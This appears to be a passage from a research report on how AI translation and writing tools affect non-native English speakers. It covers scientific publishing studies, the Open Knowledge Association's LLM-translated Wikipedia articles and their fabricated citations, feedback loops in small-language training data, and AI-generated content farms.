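There is even less evidence of lasting contact. On 30 April, about a month after the restaurant story, the journalist St. Michel (2026) wrote in *Make Believe Bonus* that the whole episode already felt like "ancient history". This is one observer's impression, and some of the people who met that week may still be talking. Le Pogam and Musk did stay in touch, but by late October Le Pogam had begun posting in English, so their contact no longer depended on automatic translation.

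The platforms could easily measure lasting contact between people with no language in common. They know which language each author writes in and who replies to whom, so they could report how many such pairs were still exchanging posts a month after their first contact.

Outside researchers have a harder job, and no study with results on X's change seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Does Automatic Translation Reshape Political Attitudes?* proposes a study of whether seeing translated foreign posts changes people's political views. It would treat the worldwide launch as a natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but can use to compare people who were exposed to something with people who were not.

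Finding people who were not exposed to automatic translation will be difficult. American users got it in late March and most of the world on 7 April, which leaves less than two weeks to compare them. Readers who later turned translation off probably already differed from those who kept it on. X was also changing its recommendations at about the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of being able to read foreign posts with the effect of seeing many more of them.

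## What has AI writing help done for scientists who are not native English speakers?

The best-measured evidence on what happens when people who struggle with English get cheap help writing it comes from science. Social platforms publish almost nothing about who talks to whom, but scientific papers list dates, authors and institutions, so researchers can compare what the same person wrote before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some conferences also publish their reviews, including those of papers they rejected. Most scientists can read English and check a draft, though, so they resemble Ravi more than Sunita.

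### Before ChatGPT

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities between June and October 2021. They classed English proficiency as moderate in Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine and low in Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal. Among people who had published only one paper in English, the moderate group took 47 percent longer than native speakers to read an English paper, and the low group took 91 percent longer. For a PhD student, the extra reading time could add up to 19 working days a year. Writing a first draft took the moderate group 51 percent longer and the low group 30 percent longer.

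More than a third of these second-language authors said a journal had rejected one of their papers because of its English, compared with 14 percent of native speakers. Across all career stages, about 43 percent said reviewers often or always asked them to improve their English, compared with 3 percent of native speakers.

To check that language was the cause, the survey also had respondents estimate how long the same tasks would take in their first language. Second-language researchers said they would need less time in their own language than native speakers needed in English. The percentages are rough because they rest on people's own estimates, and because a reviewer who complains about the English may also have other doubts.

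Japanese researchers tended to pay professional editors. Most researchers from Bangladesh and Nepal had neither a paid editor nor a friend to check their English, so they had the most to gain from a free tool. Income and gender add to the effect of language. According to a later study by Amano and Dean, cited in *Picture an Astronomer* (2025), women from lower-income countries who are not native English speakers publish up to 60 to 70 percent fewer English-language papers than male native speakers from rich countries.

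The survey probably understates the problem, because it included only people who had already published in English. Experienced second-language researchers wrote about as quickly as native speakers, and Amano and colleagues suspect many slower writers had already left science. Some barriers had nothing to do with writing. About half of the early-career researchers surveyed from Japan and Spain often or always avoided giving talks in English.

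### Who took up the tools?

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, estimated how much AI-written text appeared in two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. They treated each paper's introduction and discussion as a mixture of human and AI sentences:

P(sentence) = (1 − α) × P(sentence | human) + α × P(sentence | AI)

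The two probabilities on the right come from word patterns in known human and AI text. The software then finds the value of α, the AI share, that best fits the whole paper.

In papers from non-English-speaking countries, the average share of text flagged as AI-written rose from 3.8 percent before ChatGPT to 19.3 percent afterwards. In English-speaking countries it rose from 5.7 to 17.1 percent. The figures from before ChatGPT must be mostly false alarms, so the rises are more informative than the levels. After adjusting for journal, subfield and other differences between papers, Liu and colleagues estimate that the share rose about 2 percentage points more in non-English-speaking countries. Individual countries differed more, with a rise of 10.2 points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands, where most people speak English well.

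Use of AI writing help also grew faster among junior and less-cited scientists and at lower-ranked institutions. But among first authors, who usually write the draft, those in non-English-speaking countries increased their use by nearly the same amount regardless of seniority or citation record.

The method misses most light proofreading, so it mainly measures heavier rewriting and generation. It also classifies people by where they work, so a Chinese researcher in Boston counts as part of the English-speaking group. Still, Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?* describes a separate study of over a million papers that found a similar pattern, with more AI use in countries with fewer English speakers.

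### More papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues asked whether researchers wrote more after they started using LLMs. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

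To detect LLM use, the researchers took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them and measured how the word choice changed. They counted a later abstract as LLM-assisted if its word choice was similar enough to that of the rewrites, and counted authors as "adopters" from their first such abstract onward.

The researchers then compared adopters' monthly output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using an LLM. In simplified form:

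effect = (adopters after ÷ adopters before) ÷ (non-adopters after ÷ non-adopters before) − 1

Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI writing tools increased their output of preprints, relative to similar non-adopters, by about 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. For example, the increase would be 36 percent if adopters went from 2 preprints a year to 3 while similar non-adopters went from 2 to 2.2 (1.5 ÷ 1.1 − 1).

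The gains were larger for authors who were less likely to be native speakers:

| Increase in output after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the 43.0 percent. A figure caption gives 37.7 percent for this group and 43.0 percent for all authors with East Asian names. Both are well above 23.7 percent.) An increase of 89 percent would turn two preprints a year into nearly four.

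Names are an unreliable sign of someone's native language, since a person called Chen may have grown up speaking English in Ohio. Authors with Asian names who worked in the US, Britain, Canada or Australia also gained a lot, and the difference between them and their counterparts in Asia was statistically significant only on bioRxiv. Many of them presumably learned English as a second language too, so language could explain the gains in both groups, but so could other things the groups have in common.

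More seriously, the study cannot show that LLMs caused the increase. It counts scientists as adopters from the first paper its detector flags, so those who post more papers have more chances to be counted. If the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of abstracts written without an LLM, someone who posts one such paper has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, and someone who posts ten has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The comparison allows for scientists who are always prolific, but not for those who happen to be starting a busy year. Scientists might also turn to ChatGPT because they have a lot of finished results to write up.

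Some errors instead make the measured gain smaller. Authors who edit LLM text heavily escape detection and are counted as non-adopters. The detector also covers only abstracts and cannot identify which co-author used the tool. Liu and colleagues found a much weaker link in biomedicine, where scientists whose AI use rose most published only slightly more than others. The *Science* percentages are probably upper estimates of the tools' effect. The gap between the two groups of authors is harder to attribute to bias, because the bias would have to be much stronger in Asia.

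The data also end in June 2024, and the LLMs of 2026 write far better than the ones these authors had.

### Did the gap between scientists narrow?

Larger percentage gains for second-language authors should narrow the gap in output, but Kwon and Yang (2025), in *Large Language Models in Academia*, found that native speakers pulled further ahead. They followed 4,582 computer scientists who already had jobs at 194 leading US universities, so language was probably less of an obstacle for this group than for a scientist in Hanoi.

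*Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) compares fields that depend heavily on writing, such as marketing, with fields that depend on it less, such as geometry. Relative to 2022, the share of first authors from poorer countries rose about 3.7 percentage points more in the writing-heavy fields in 2023, and 2.9 points more in 2024. The study found no clear sign of a broader shift in total output or highly cited papers. The comparison tests income more than language, because the poorer group includes India and Nigeria, where English is an official language, and excludes China. But the result fits the study's main argument that a writing tool helps people publish research they could already do, but doesn't give them a laboratory, data or contacts.

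Good English also cannot change a reviewer's opinion of the subject. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examines reviews of research on language technology. About 15 percent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English showed bias over the language studied, compared with 0.4 percent for papers on English.

### Polished prose as a sign of quality

Reviewers have long treated good writing as a rough sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is, using a standard readability formula:

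reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

They reversed the sign so that longer sentences and longer words gave a higher complexity score. Raising the average from 1.8 to 2.0 syllables a word, for example by writing "utilise" instead of "use", adds 17 points. For preprints written since 2023, they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality.

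Among papers with no sign of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often hides weak science.

That is plausible, since authors with the least to say may let the model rewrite the most. But the same pattern would appear if reviewers simply disliked prose that sounded like ChatGPT. *Conversion Without Redistribution* cites Lepp and Smith's study of almost 80,000 peer reviews, in which language bias persisted after ChatGPT's release, possibly because reviewers had begun to associate its style with certain authors. The reversal also concerns complex writing among assisted papers, so it does not show that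 assisted papers are worse overall. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, studied 69,209 health informatics papers and found no consistent difference in citations between assisted and unassisted papers over equal periods. But all of those papers had been published, so the weakest submissions had already been filtered out.

Reviewers seem to have stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary. To find out whether reviewers or papers had changed, Zheng (*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, 2026) compared 124,615 human reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 with AI reviews of submissions from the same years. Other researchers had generated all the AI reviews in early 2025 with one prompt, so the AI applied the same standards to old and new papers. If only the papers had changed, the AI's scores should have shown the change.

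In 2018–2020, human scores were 0.075 standard deviations higher for abstracts with more long, non-technical words than 90 percent of the others than for abstracts with an average number. By 2023–2025, the difference was 0.002. For the AI reviewer, it was 0.109 in the earlier years and 0.094 in the later ones. The link between long words and human scores was therefore weak to begin with and has almost disappeared. However, the figures vary from year to year (the human one was already close to zero in 2020) and cover only abstracts from one conference.

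*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), an earlier analysis of ICLR, found that papers that were harder to read were accepted more often after LLMs became common, the opposite of the pattern in Kusumegi and colleagues' data. When Zheng repeated the analysis on abstracts and controlled for factors such as team size, none of the readability measures was associated with acceptance.

Polished prose is no longer a sign of careful work now that AI tools can produce it, which is partly good for scientists who write in English as a second language. Polish also depended on whether a scientist had grown up with English or could pay an editor, so good scientists with clumsy English looked worse than they were. One editor who contributed to *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) now sends fewer manuscripts back for language checks. Another contributor warns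 that more papers in correct English have not meant better research. Reviewers now have to judge the research itself, which takes longer, and they have more papers to judge.

### Closer to American English

In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) studied 5.65 million English-language articles from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They started with 65 words and word stems associated with AI writing, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and kept those whose use in a field had at least quadrupled. They counted an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained at least one of them.

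A language model then turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, which the researchers compared with those of US articles from the same field and year. Identical texts would get a similarity score of 1, and the average article scored 0.82. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted articles moved closer to the US ones than other articles in the same journals did, by about 0.0015 in 2023 and 0.004 in 2024.

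These changes are small. Scores typically varied by 0.03 from article to article, so the 2024 shift is about an eighth of the normal variation. It was larger for teams from a single country (0.005) than for international teams (0.003), and larger where the local language is distant from English. The result held when the researchers compared everything with US articles from 2021, so Americans and foreigners using the same chatbot doesn't fully explain it. When they required two AI-associated words instead of one, the shift appeared only in 2024.

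The word list may identify different kinds of people in different years, because someone who wrote "delve" in 2024 had quite possibly used ChatGPT, while someone who wrote it in 2021 just liked the word. The similarity score also mixes style with subject matter, although comparing articles within the same journal and year removes some of the effect of subject matter.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, found a related change in 21 million abstracts. In 2024, words became longer and sentences simpler, most of all among Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors and hardly at all among German and French ones. To check whether LLMs could be responsible, the researchers had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese authors had written in 2020, and the same changes appeared. Polishing changed native speakers' abstracts in the same direction,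 but the differences between the two groups largely remained.

The content of papers may be converging too. Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, measured how much the abstracts of 13,847 articles differed from recent abstracts in the same field. Authors at institutions outside the main English-speaking countries used to score higher, but most of their lead disappeared after 2022. Safari and Babaei did not observe who used AI, and their measure cannot distinguish unusual ideas from unusual wording.

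Whether convergence on American or British English counts as inclusion depends partly on what scientists had to do before. Journals expected something close to that English long before ChatGPT, and scientists paid editors to supply it or risked rejection. A free tool that does the same job lets more people meet a standard they did not choose. A Nepali ecologist who gets a paper accepted with its help has benefited, even if the abstract now sounds American.

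AI writing help may create dependence by making polished English easy to produce and so raising the standard. If nearly every submission reads smoothly, an author who writes without help will stand out more than before, and using the tool will no longer be a choice. Authors also depend on companies whose models tend to produce particular styles of English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) attributes the pull toward American norms to training text that is mostly English, especially American English. Some writers want to keep other habits. Iker, a Spanish-speaking contributor to *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, described anonymous reviewers objecting to choices in his English, some of them deliberate.

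So far, the evidence that AI writing help improves inclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it makes writing less varied. The measured loss of variety is small, while the disadvantages that Amano and colleagues documented were large. But nobody has shown that journals now reject fewer papers over language, or tested whether reviewers have become harsher toward unpolished English. Findings on either question could change this assessment.

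### Do reviewers rely more on prestige?

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely on the author's reputation or university instead. That would hurt many of the scientists the tools help, since Liu and colleagues found that AI writing grew fastest at lower-ranked institutions.

This is still a prediction. The available experiments test AI reviewers, which some journals might adopt to cope with the extra papers. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), an AI reviewer gave identical manuscripts lower quality scores when the authors came from less prestigious institutions. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the prestige of a scientist's previous journals carried 5.7 times as much weight as that of their institution, though it compared *Nature* with an obscure journal. An AI reviewer might therefore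 give high scores to a scientist from an unknown university who had already published in a famous journal, and low scores to colleagues who had not.

Zheng's method could test whether human reviewers give an author's institution more weight than they did in 2018. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, so the test would need a journal that shows them. If reviewers do give institutions more weight, as predicted, hiding names is the simplest protection.

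### From journals to forums

Making writing easier probably leads people to write more on forums too. Ravi can draft a post in English, have an AI tool polish it and check the result, much as a second-language scientist can, so he should be more likely to post. Polished prose should also become a less useful sign of care, perhaps faster than in science, because a forum reader gives a post a few seconds and often knows nothing else about its author.

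The gains are unlikely to be as large in online discussion. Scientists need publications for their careers, so they have a reason to turn time saved on writing into more papers. Ravi may spend the time he saves fixing pumps. A journal editor also has to decide on every submission, while a forum post can go unread, so doubling the number of posts from second-language speakers might bring far fewer than twice as many replies.

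None of these studies measured conversation. An author can spend weeks on a preprint and never answer a question about it, while a forum post may need a reply within the hour. The closest thing to a live exchange in this evidence is the conference talk. Many of Amano and colleagues' early-career respondents avoided giving talks, and improving their written English would not have helped them answer questions from the audience. The before-and-after comparisons of individual authors also include only people who published before they used an LLM, so they cannot show what happens to someone like Sunita, who could not have written a paper without one.

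## What did Wikipedia learn from AI-translated articles?

Someone who translates an encyclopedia article has to vouch for another person's claims and the books cited to support them, whereas scientists who polish their own papers know what they meant to claim. Wikipedia's records are public, so anyone can compare a translation with the original, look up its sources and read the arguments about it. In early 2026, English Wikipedia's editors argued at length about the work of one small Swiss non-profit.

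### Stipends and prompts

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays people to write for Wikipedia, mostly by translating articles into languages that lack them. It recruits in countries with few Wikipedia editors and a low cost of living. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports 80 translators and 10,000 articles in three years, about half of them in Spanish and Portuguese (*Ten thousand translated articles*, 2026). He had earlier reported 13,000 articles, including 4,800 in English, on English Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard (copy on the search service Kagi, 2026). OKA says its articles get 25 million views a year, or about seven a day for each of 10,000 articles.

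New translators get $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.29 an hour. After a trial period the stipend rises to as much as $452, or $525 to $634 for people who mentor others. Zimmermann says this is above the minimum wage where the translators live. Some editors called it exploitation, while another pointed out that average income is about $139 a month in Nigeria and $159 in India.

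In OKA's published instructions, a translator copies an article's source code (the text plus the markup for links and citations) into an LLM with a ready-made prompt. The LLM returns an English version with most of the markup converted. The translator then corrects it against the original (post-editing), checks each link and reference, and submits the article. OKA recommends Claude and ChatGPT because it found that Gemini often summarised or skipped passages. The prompt ends with an instruction not to add text missing from the original. Zimmermann added this instruction only on 26 January 2026, after another editor suggested it.

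### Fluent inventions

Editors first complained about OKA in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, objecting to clumsy English and to articles that duplicated existing ones. LLMs produced much clearer drafts, and by 2026 the most serious complaints were about well-written but unsupported passages.

One French article had an empty section headed "River transport", which the English AI translation filled with text. A draft about the La Bourdonnayes, a French noble family, cited page 147 of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a French-speaking editor, checked the page and found other families, listed alphabetically from Cadelac to Cado. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* brought the dispute to a wider audience.

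The worst article Lebleu found was about the French Senate election of 1879. Only half of it came from the French original. The new half cited two pages of a dictionary of ministers as a source for the voting system, but those pages describe four men who had died long before the election.

Lebleu noticed that problems tended to occur where the original had empty sections or unsourced paragraphs. OKA's instructions may have contributed by letting translators of a poorly sourced article leave out the unsourced parts, skip the article, or translate everything and find new sources. The last option requires research, and an LLM will readily produce a citation that looks right but may not be. Zimmermann similarly thought that the main danger arises when a translator starts filling gaps, rather than from translation itself.

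### How many of the articles are wrong?

Zimmermann's main defence is that editors have flagged well under 1 percent of OKA's articles for problems of this kind, and that the problems affected only a small part of most of those articles. He argues that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or mass suspensions of translators.

But editors can flag an error only if someone has looked closely enough to notice it:

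share flagged = share with a serious error × share of those that someone checks properly

If 10 percent of the articles had a serious error and editors properly checked one in twenty of those, they would flag 0.5 percent of all the articles. They would flag the same share if only 1 percent had a serious error and they properly checked half of those. The same flagging rate can therefore result from error rates that differ tenfold.

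The noticeboard discussion preserved by Kagi suggests that proper checks are rare. Toadspike, an editor who defended OKA, described an article with serious problems that several reviewers missed before another caught them. Toadspike explained that reviewers of new articles are not expected to compare every sentence with its source. Another editor spent an hour trying to verify four sources. At that pace, checking four sources in each of the 4,800 English articles would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Zimmermann wrote that he was "quite sure" people would find more examples if they looked.

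The 10,000 articles also include thousands that English Wikipedia's editors had little reason to read. If all 100 flagged articles, or 1 percent of the total, were in English, the rate among English articles could be as high as 2 percent.

Lebleu's spot check is more informative, though it covered only the first five articles translated from French in Wikipedia's list of OKA translations. Two were accurate apart from a few swapped words. One was very good but cited different offline books from the original, without explanation. One contained new unsourced sentences, including a claim about military service that the article later contradicted. The fifth was the article on the Senate election. Lebleu concluded that the average OKA translation was "certainly good" but that errors remained, especially text that the cited sources did not support.

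One of the five articles was seriously bad, but with so small a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent. A very low rate is less likely, since if only 1 percent of articles were that bad, a random five would include one only about 5 percent of the time. But the five were not random, and errors may be concentrated among a few people. Piotr Konieczny, another defender of OKA, noted that the translator who wrote the Senate article had written none of the other four. Zimmermann agreed that two translators had caused quite a few of the problems, and told them to review all their earlier work before creating anything new.

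Checking four sources in each of five articles by each of the 80 translators would show whether the problems were confined to a few translators. This would take about 400 hours.

People who check translations need to know both languages. An editor who did not read Polish used Google Translate to check an article about a street in Warsaw and questioned several phrases. Some were real errors. The translation said two architects had "built" a house they had designed, and described another house as having rounded windows, which were not in the original. But the editor also questioned "glazed staircase", which was a defensible translation.

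AI-text detectors can help other projects narrow down which articles to check. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, which supports people who write Wikipedia articles as coursework, ran a detector on 3,078 new articles. It flagged 178, which staff then spent a month reviewing. A detector would be of little use for OKA's recent articles because nearly all of them start as AI text.

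### Nine hours an article

OKA has better evidence on how much correction a draft needs. In late 2025, it analysed 1,068 hours of work on 119 articles in 10 language pairs, with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss branch of the movement behind Wikipedia. According to *Ten thousand translated articles*, translators changed 27 percent of the AI-generated text before publishing it. Of their corrections, 74 percent fixed problems the AI had introduced and 26 percent fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5 and 6 percent of the errors changed the meaning.

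Most of the errors were less serious than a false statement, but a long article can easily need a hundred corrections, and five or six of those would fix sentences that misled the reader. Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish this output unreviewed. A quarter of the corrections improved on the original, which is encouraging because it means a careful translator can also help readers of the source language. Because of the study, OKA stopped recommending Grok, which had done best in its earlier, less detailed tests.

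These figures cover only the errors that translators noticed and fixed, so they don't show how many they missed. The 119 articles may also have had more attention than usual. They took nine hours each on average, while a job advertisement quoted by 404 Media called for 5 to 20 articles a week from people working up to 40 hours, which leaves two to eight hours for each. Articles vary greatly in length, though, and Zimmermann says he pays by the hour and sets no quota. He also says some of the problem articles came from translators who produced unusually many for the hours they reported.

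### Four warnings and a block

Editors decided against banning OKA and wrote a rule that applies only to its translators. If a translator receives four valid warnings within six months for adding content that fails verification, editors will block the translator if they find another example. They may then delete the translator's work without examining each article, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

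The rule makes it easier to act on errors but doesn't help editors find them, as Toadspike pointed out. If editors caught one bad article in twenty, a translator would publish about a hundred bad ones, on average, before editors caught the fifth. If that took much longer than six months, the earlier warnings would no longer count.

The proposal also required translators to check everything they added against the cited source, which was its most contested part. One experienced translator compared this to asking a house painter to inspect the building's structure. On this view, the original article's editors are already responsible for its accuracy, and the translator only has to reproduce it. That division of labour was reasonable when editors could assume that a citation in the translation came from the original. When an LLM produces the translation, the citation might not come from the original,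 and asilvering, who wrote the proposal, argued that editors could no longer assume that OKA's offline sources were accurate.

Zimmermann objected in January that checking every offline source would make translation "effectively impossible". By April he had adopted a very similar rule, and OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence unless they have personally checked that its sources support it. As a result, translations omit good material when its source is a book the translator cannot get, which is likely to affect history and local subjects most.

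OKA is also using a second LLM to compare each finished draft with the original. This should catch invented text like the river transport section, which has no counterpart in the French article. It is less suited to catching a citation that was already wrong in the original, because the two versions would match. Zimmermann told 404 Media that early results were very good, but gave no figures, and said the second model was an addition to human review. English Wikipedia has since banned most LLM-generated text, though not translations.

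Publishing in English also leads to conversations in English. OKA requires its translators to answer messages about their articles, but in January editors temporarily blocked one who kept breaking page layouts and did not reply. It is unclear from the discussion whether language was the reason. The translator of the Warsaw article joined the noticeboard discussion. She explained her choice of "glazed", acknowledged two mistakes and also corrected the Polish article. The French or Polish volunteers who wrote the originals may gain readers through an English translation but have no contact with them.

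### Editions with almost nobody to check

Many smaller Wikipedia editions have nobody like the French speaker who was willing to look up page 147 for English Wikipedia. Machine-translated articles have swamped many of these editions, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions.

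The Inuktitut estimate includes pages with only one machine-translated paragraph, while the African estimate counts whole articles that nobody has corrected. Both are rough, but even if the true numbers were half as large, readers of these editions would often find text that no speaker of the language had checked.

The Greenlandic edition, which has since closed, was an extreme case because people who did not speak Greenlandic had written virtually all of it. OKA's translators have to know both languages, though some did not read their own work. People who can't read Greenlandic are unable to correct a machine translation into it, even if they mean well.

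A Wikipedia edition in a small language can still use AI if some of the language's speakers check the output. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project to add 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music to the Welsh edition. Summary boxes and images come from Wikidata, a multilingual database, so they need no translation. People remain responsible for all the content.

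### Can bad pages make the tools worse?

Suppose a translation tool confuses the rubber seal in a pump with a wax seal. Someone who can't read Bhojpuri uses it to add articles about machinery to the Bhojpuri Wikipedia, and no Bhojpuri speaker corrects them. An AI developer later downloads the edition as training text. Filters that remove spam or text in the wrong language let the articles through because they are tidy and mostly in Bhojpuri.

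If human writers have used the right word for a pump seal 5 times and machine-translated articles have used the wrong one 20 times, a model trained on this text will tend to favour the wrong word. Sunita, reading the pump forum in Bhojpuri, is then told to check the wax stamp instead of the pump seal. The next person to expand the Bhojpuri Wikipedia uses the new model and adds more pages with the same mistake.

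The early steps are well supported. There are many uncorrected pages, and AI developers do train on Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review (2025) notes that Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text for languages with few speakers, so errors there are harder to outweigh with correct text. Since July 2023, Wikimedia has had its own translation software, MinT, which uses several open models, including Meta's 202-language one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*. A mistake by one of those models could therefore enter an article and end up in the training text of its successor. Reddit's machine-translated threads are another possible route, since Reddit planned to let search engines index them.

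The magazine's claim about the last step, that such errors "can" make translation worse, is a sensible inference from how models learn, but it doesn't measure how much worse any tool has become.

Whether errors would keep growing depends on how much human writing remains. For illustration, suppose that a model spoils 10 percent of its sentences through its own mistakes, and also reproduces whatever share of spoiled sentences was in its training text. If half of that text comes from the previous model and half is sound human writing, then:

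new error rate = 10% + ½ × old error rate

Starting from 10 percent, the rate rises to 15, then to 17.5, and levels off at 20. If four fifths of the text came from the previous model, it would level off at 50 percent. So the rate need not keep rising forever, but the loop can do serious damage to a language in which people write little online. Better models can offset this. If half the text comes from the previous model and developers cut the new model's own mistakes to 5 percent, the rate levels off at 10 percent instead of 20.

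Machine-made text can even help in training. In back-translation, for example, a model learns to turn clumsy machine-made Bhojpuri into good English. The danger is greater when a model learns to write Bhojpuri by imitating the clumsy text. The damage would therefore be more noticeable when speakers of small languages read English discussions in translation than when English speakers read translations of their posts. Developers who use back-translation also know which sentences are synthetic and can limit their share, whereas a developer who downloads a small Wikipedia usually cannot tell which sentences are machine-made.

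Recent scores show no sign of a general decline, since Tencent's new model scored far higher on smaller languages than its previous one. But an average over 64 languages could hide a decline in a few. Polluted training text might also be holding the tools back while other improvements raise the scores.

A developer could measure the effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with a small edition's uncorrected pages and one without, and having speakers grade translations in both directions. Identifying the pages would be the hard part, because it takes the same scarce speakers who could have corrected them. Closing an edition, as happened with Greenlandic, stops new bad pages from appearing there but does not remove the old ones from copies developers have already downloaded.

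## Do the same tools bring more low-effort and deceptive content into English feeds?

AI tools have helped people who know little English fill English-language feeds with low-effort and sometimes hateful content, and have helped covert political campaigns pose as Americans. But platforms were already paying for junk before the tools were good, and nobody has shown that people outside English-speaking countries produce worse material than those inside them.

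Low-effort content and deceptive content are separate problems. For example, a channel of AI-generated monkey cartoons may not deceive anyone, and a fake think tank can take months of work.

### Earning money from viewers abroad

Someone in Pakistan who wanted British viewers once had to write in English or pay somebody who could. Now an LLM can write the script, an image model can make the pictures and a speech synthesiser can narrate.

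Advertisers generally pay more to reach people in rich countries. Suppose a platform pays $1 per thousand views in Britain and 10 cents in Pakistan (both figures are invented). A creator would earn $1,500 from 1.5 million British views but would need 15 million Pakistani views to earn the same. The money also goes further where wages are low. The journalist Max Read, cited by The Decoder, says most producers of "AI slop" (low-quality AI content made in bulk) live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage.

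*The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a man in Pakistan who told reporters he earned about $1,500 a month from one Facebook page. The page, Britain Today, had 192,000 followers and attacked Muslims and immigrants. He said that AI had made everything on it, including its name, though he also copied real protest videos from other platforms. Meta paid him through its creator programme, then deleted the page after the reporters flagged it.

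He is a devout Muslim and said his English was too poor to understand the posts. The reporters doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues, but he didn't need good English to make the videos. Sunita, by contrast, would know what her translated pump report was supposed to say.

In *Hate for profit* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, traced 128 Facebook pages and groups to a commercial network in Sri Lanka. The pages and groups posed as British, mostly posted against migrants, and had a combined 1.6 million followers and members (counting people once for each page or group they followed). A few pages also posted in favour of immigration, which suggests the owners cared more about clicks than about the cause.

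The man behind the network claims to have earned $300,000, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He sells courses on making money this way, so he has a reason to exaggerate.

A larger operation, run mostly from Vietnam, publishes invented news about politicians, celebrities and sport to draw readers to websites that carry advertising. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) counted 340 pages and 355,296 posts since 2025. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 per post. Of the 5,894 posts they checked from the pages about Canadian news, 54 percent were false or unsupported. The network told the same invented story about politicians from opposing parties.

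### How much of it reaches people?

The most quoted figure for video comes from Kapwing, a video-editing company that opened a new YouTube account and found that AI had generated 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, or 21 percent, according to TechSpot. The test used a single account with no viewing history, so a regular user's feed could look quite different. Kapwing also checked the top 100 channels in each of 150 countries. It classed 278 of the 15,000 as AI slop and estimated that together they earned $117 million a year, Daily Dot reports.

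The slop channel with the most subscribers, Cuentos Facinantes, is in the United States, according to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. Its name is a misspelling of the Spanish for "fascinating tales", so it presumably makes videos for Spanish speakers. People in English-speaking countries can also use the tools to reach foreign audiences.

Counts of generated videos are much larger, but they don't measure how many reach feeds, and many of the videos may never be shared. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the figures that six providers publish and gets about 6.2 billion videos a year, including 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine, the video tool from Musk's AI company.

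The most careful estimate for text covers web pages rather than feeds. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. It was 12 percent on the sites that other important sites link to most and 28 percent on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs.

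Pew Research Center (2026) got a much lower figure from 490,000 English-language pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, Pew found signs of AI writing or editing on about 10 percent of the pages sampled in July 2026, though the share was 35 percent among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch. Both teams used the same open detector, but Pew reported only the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also estimated the share it missed. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with very little text, which may explain part of the gap.

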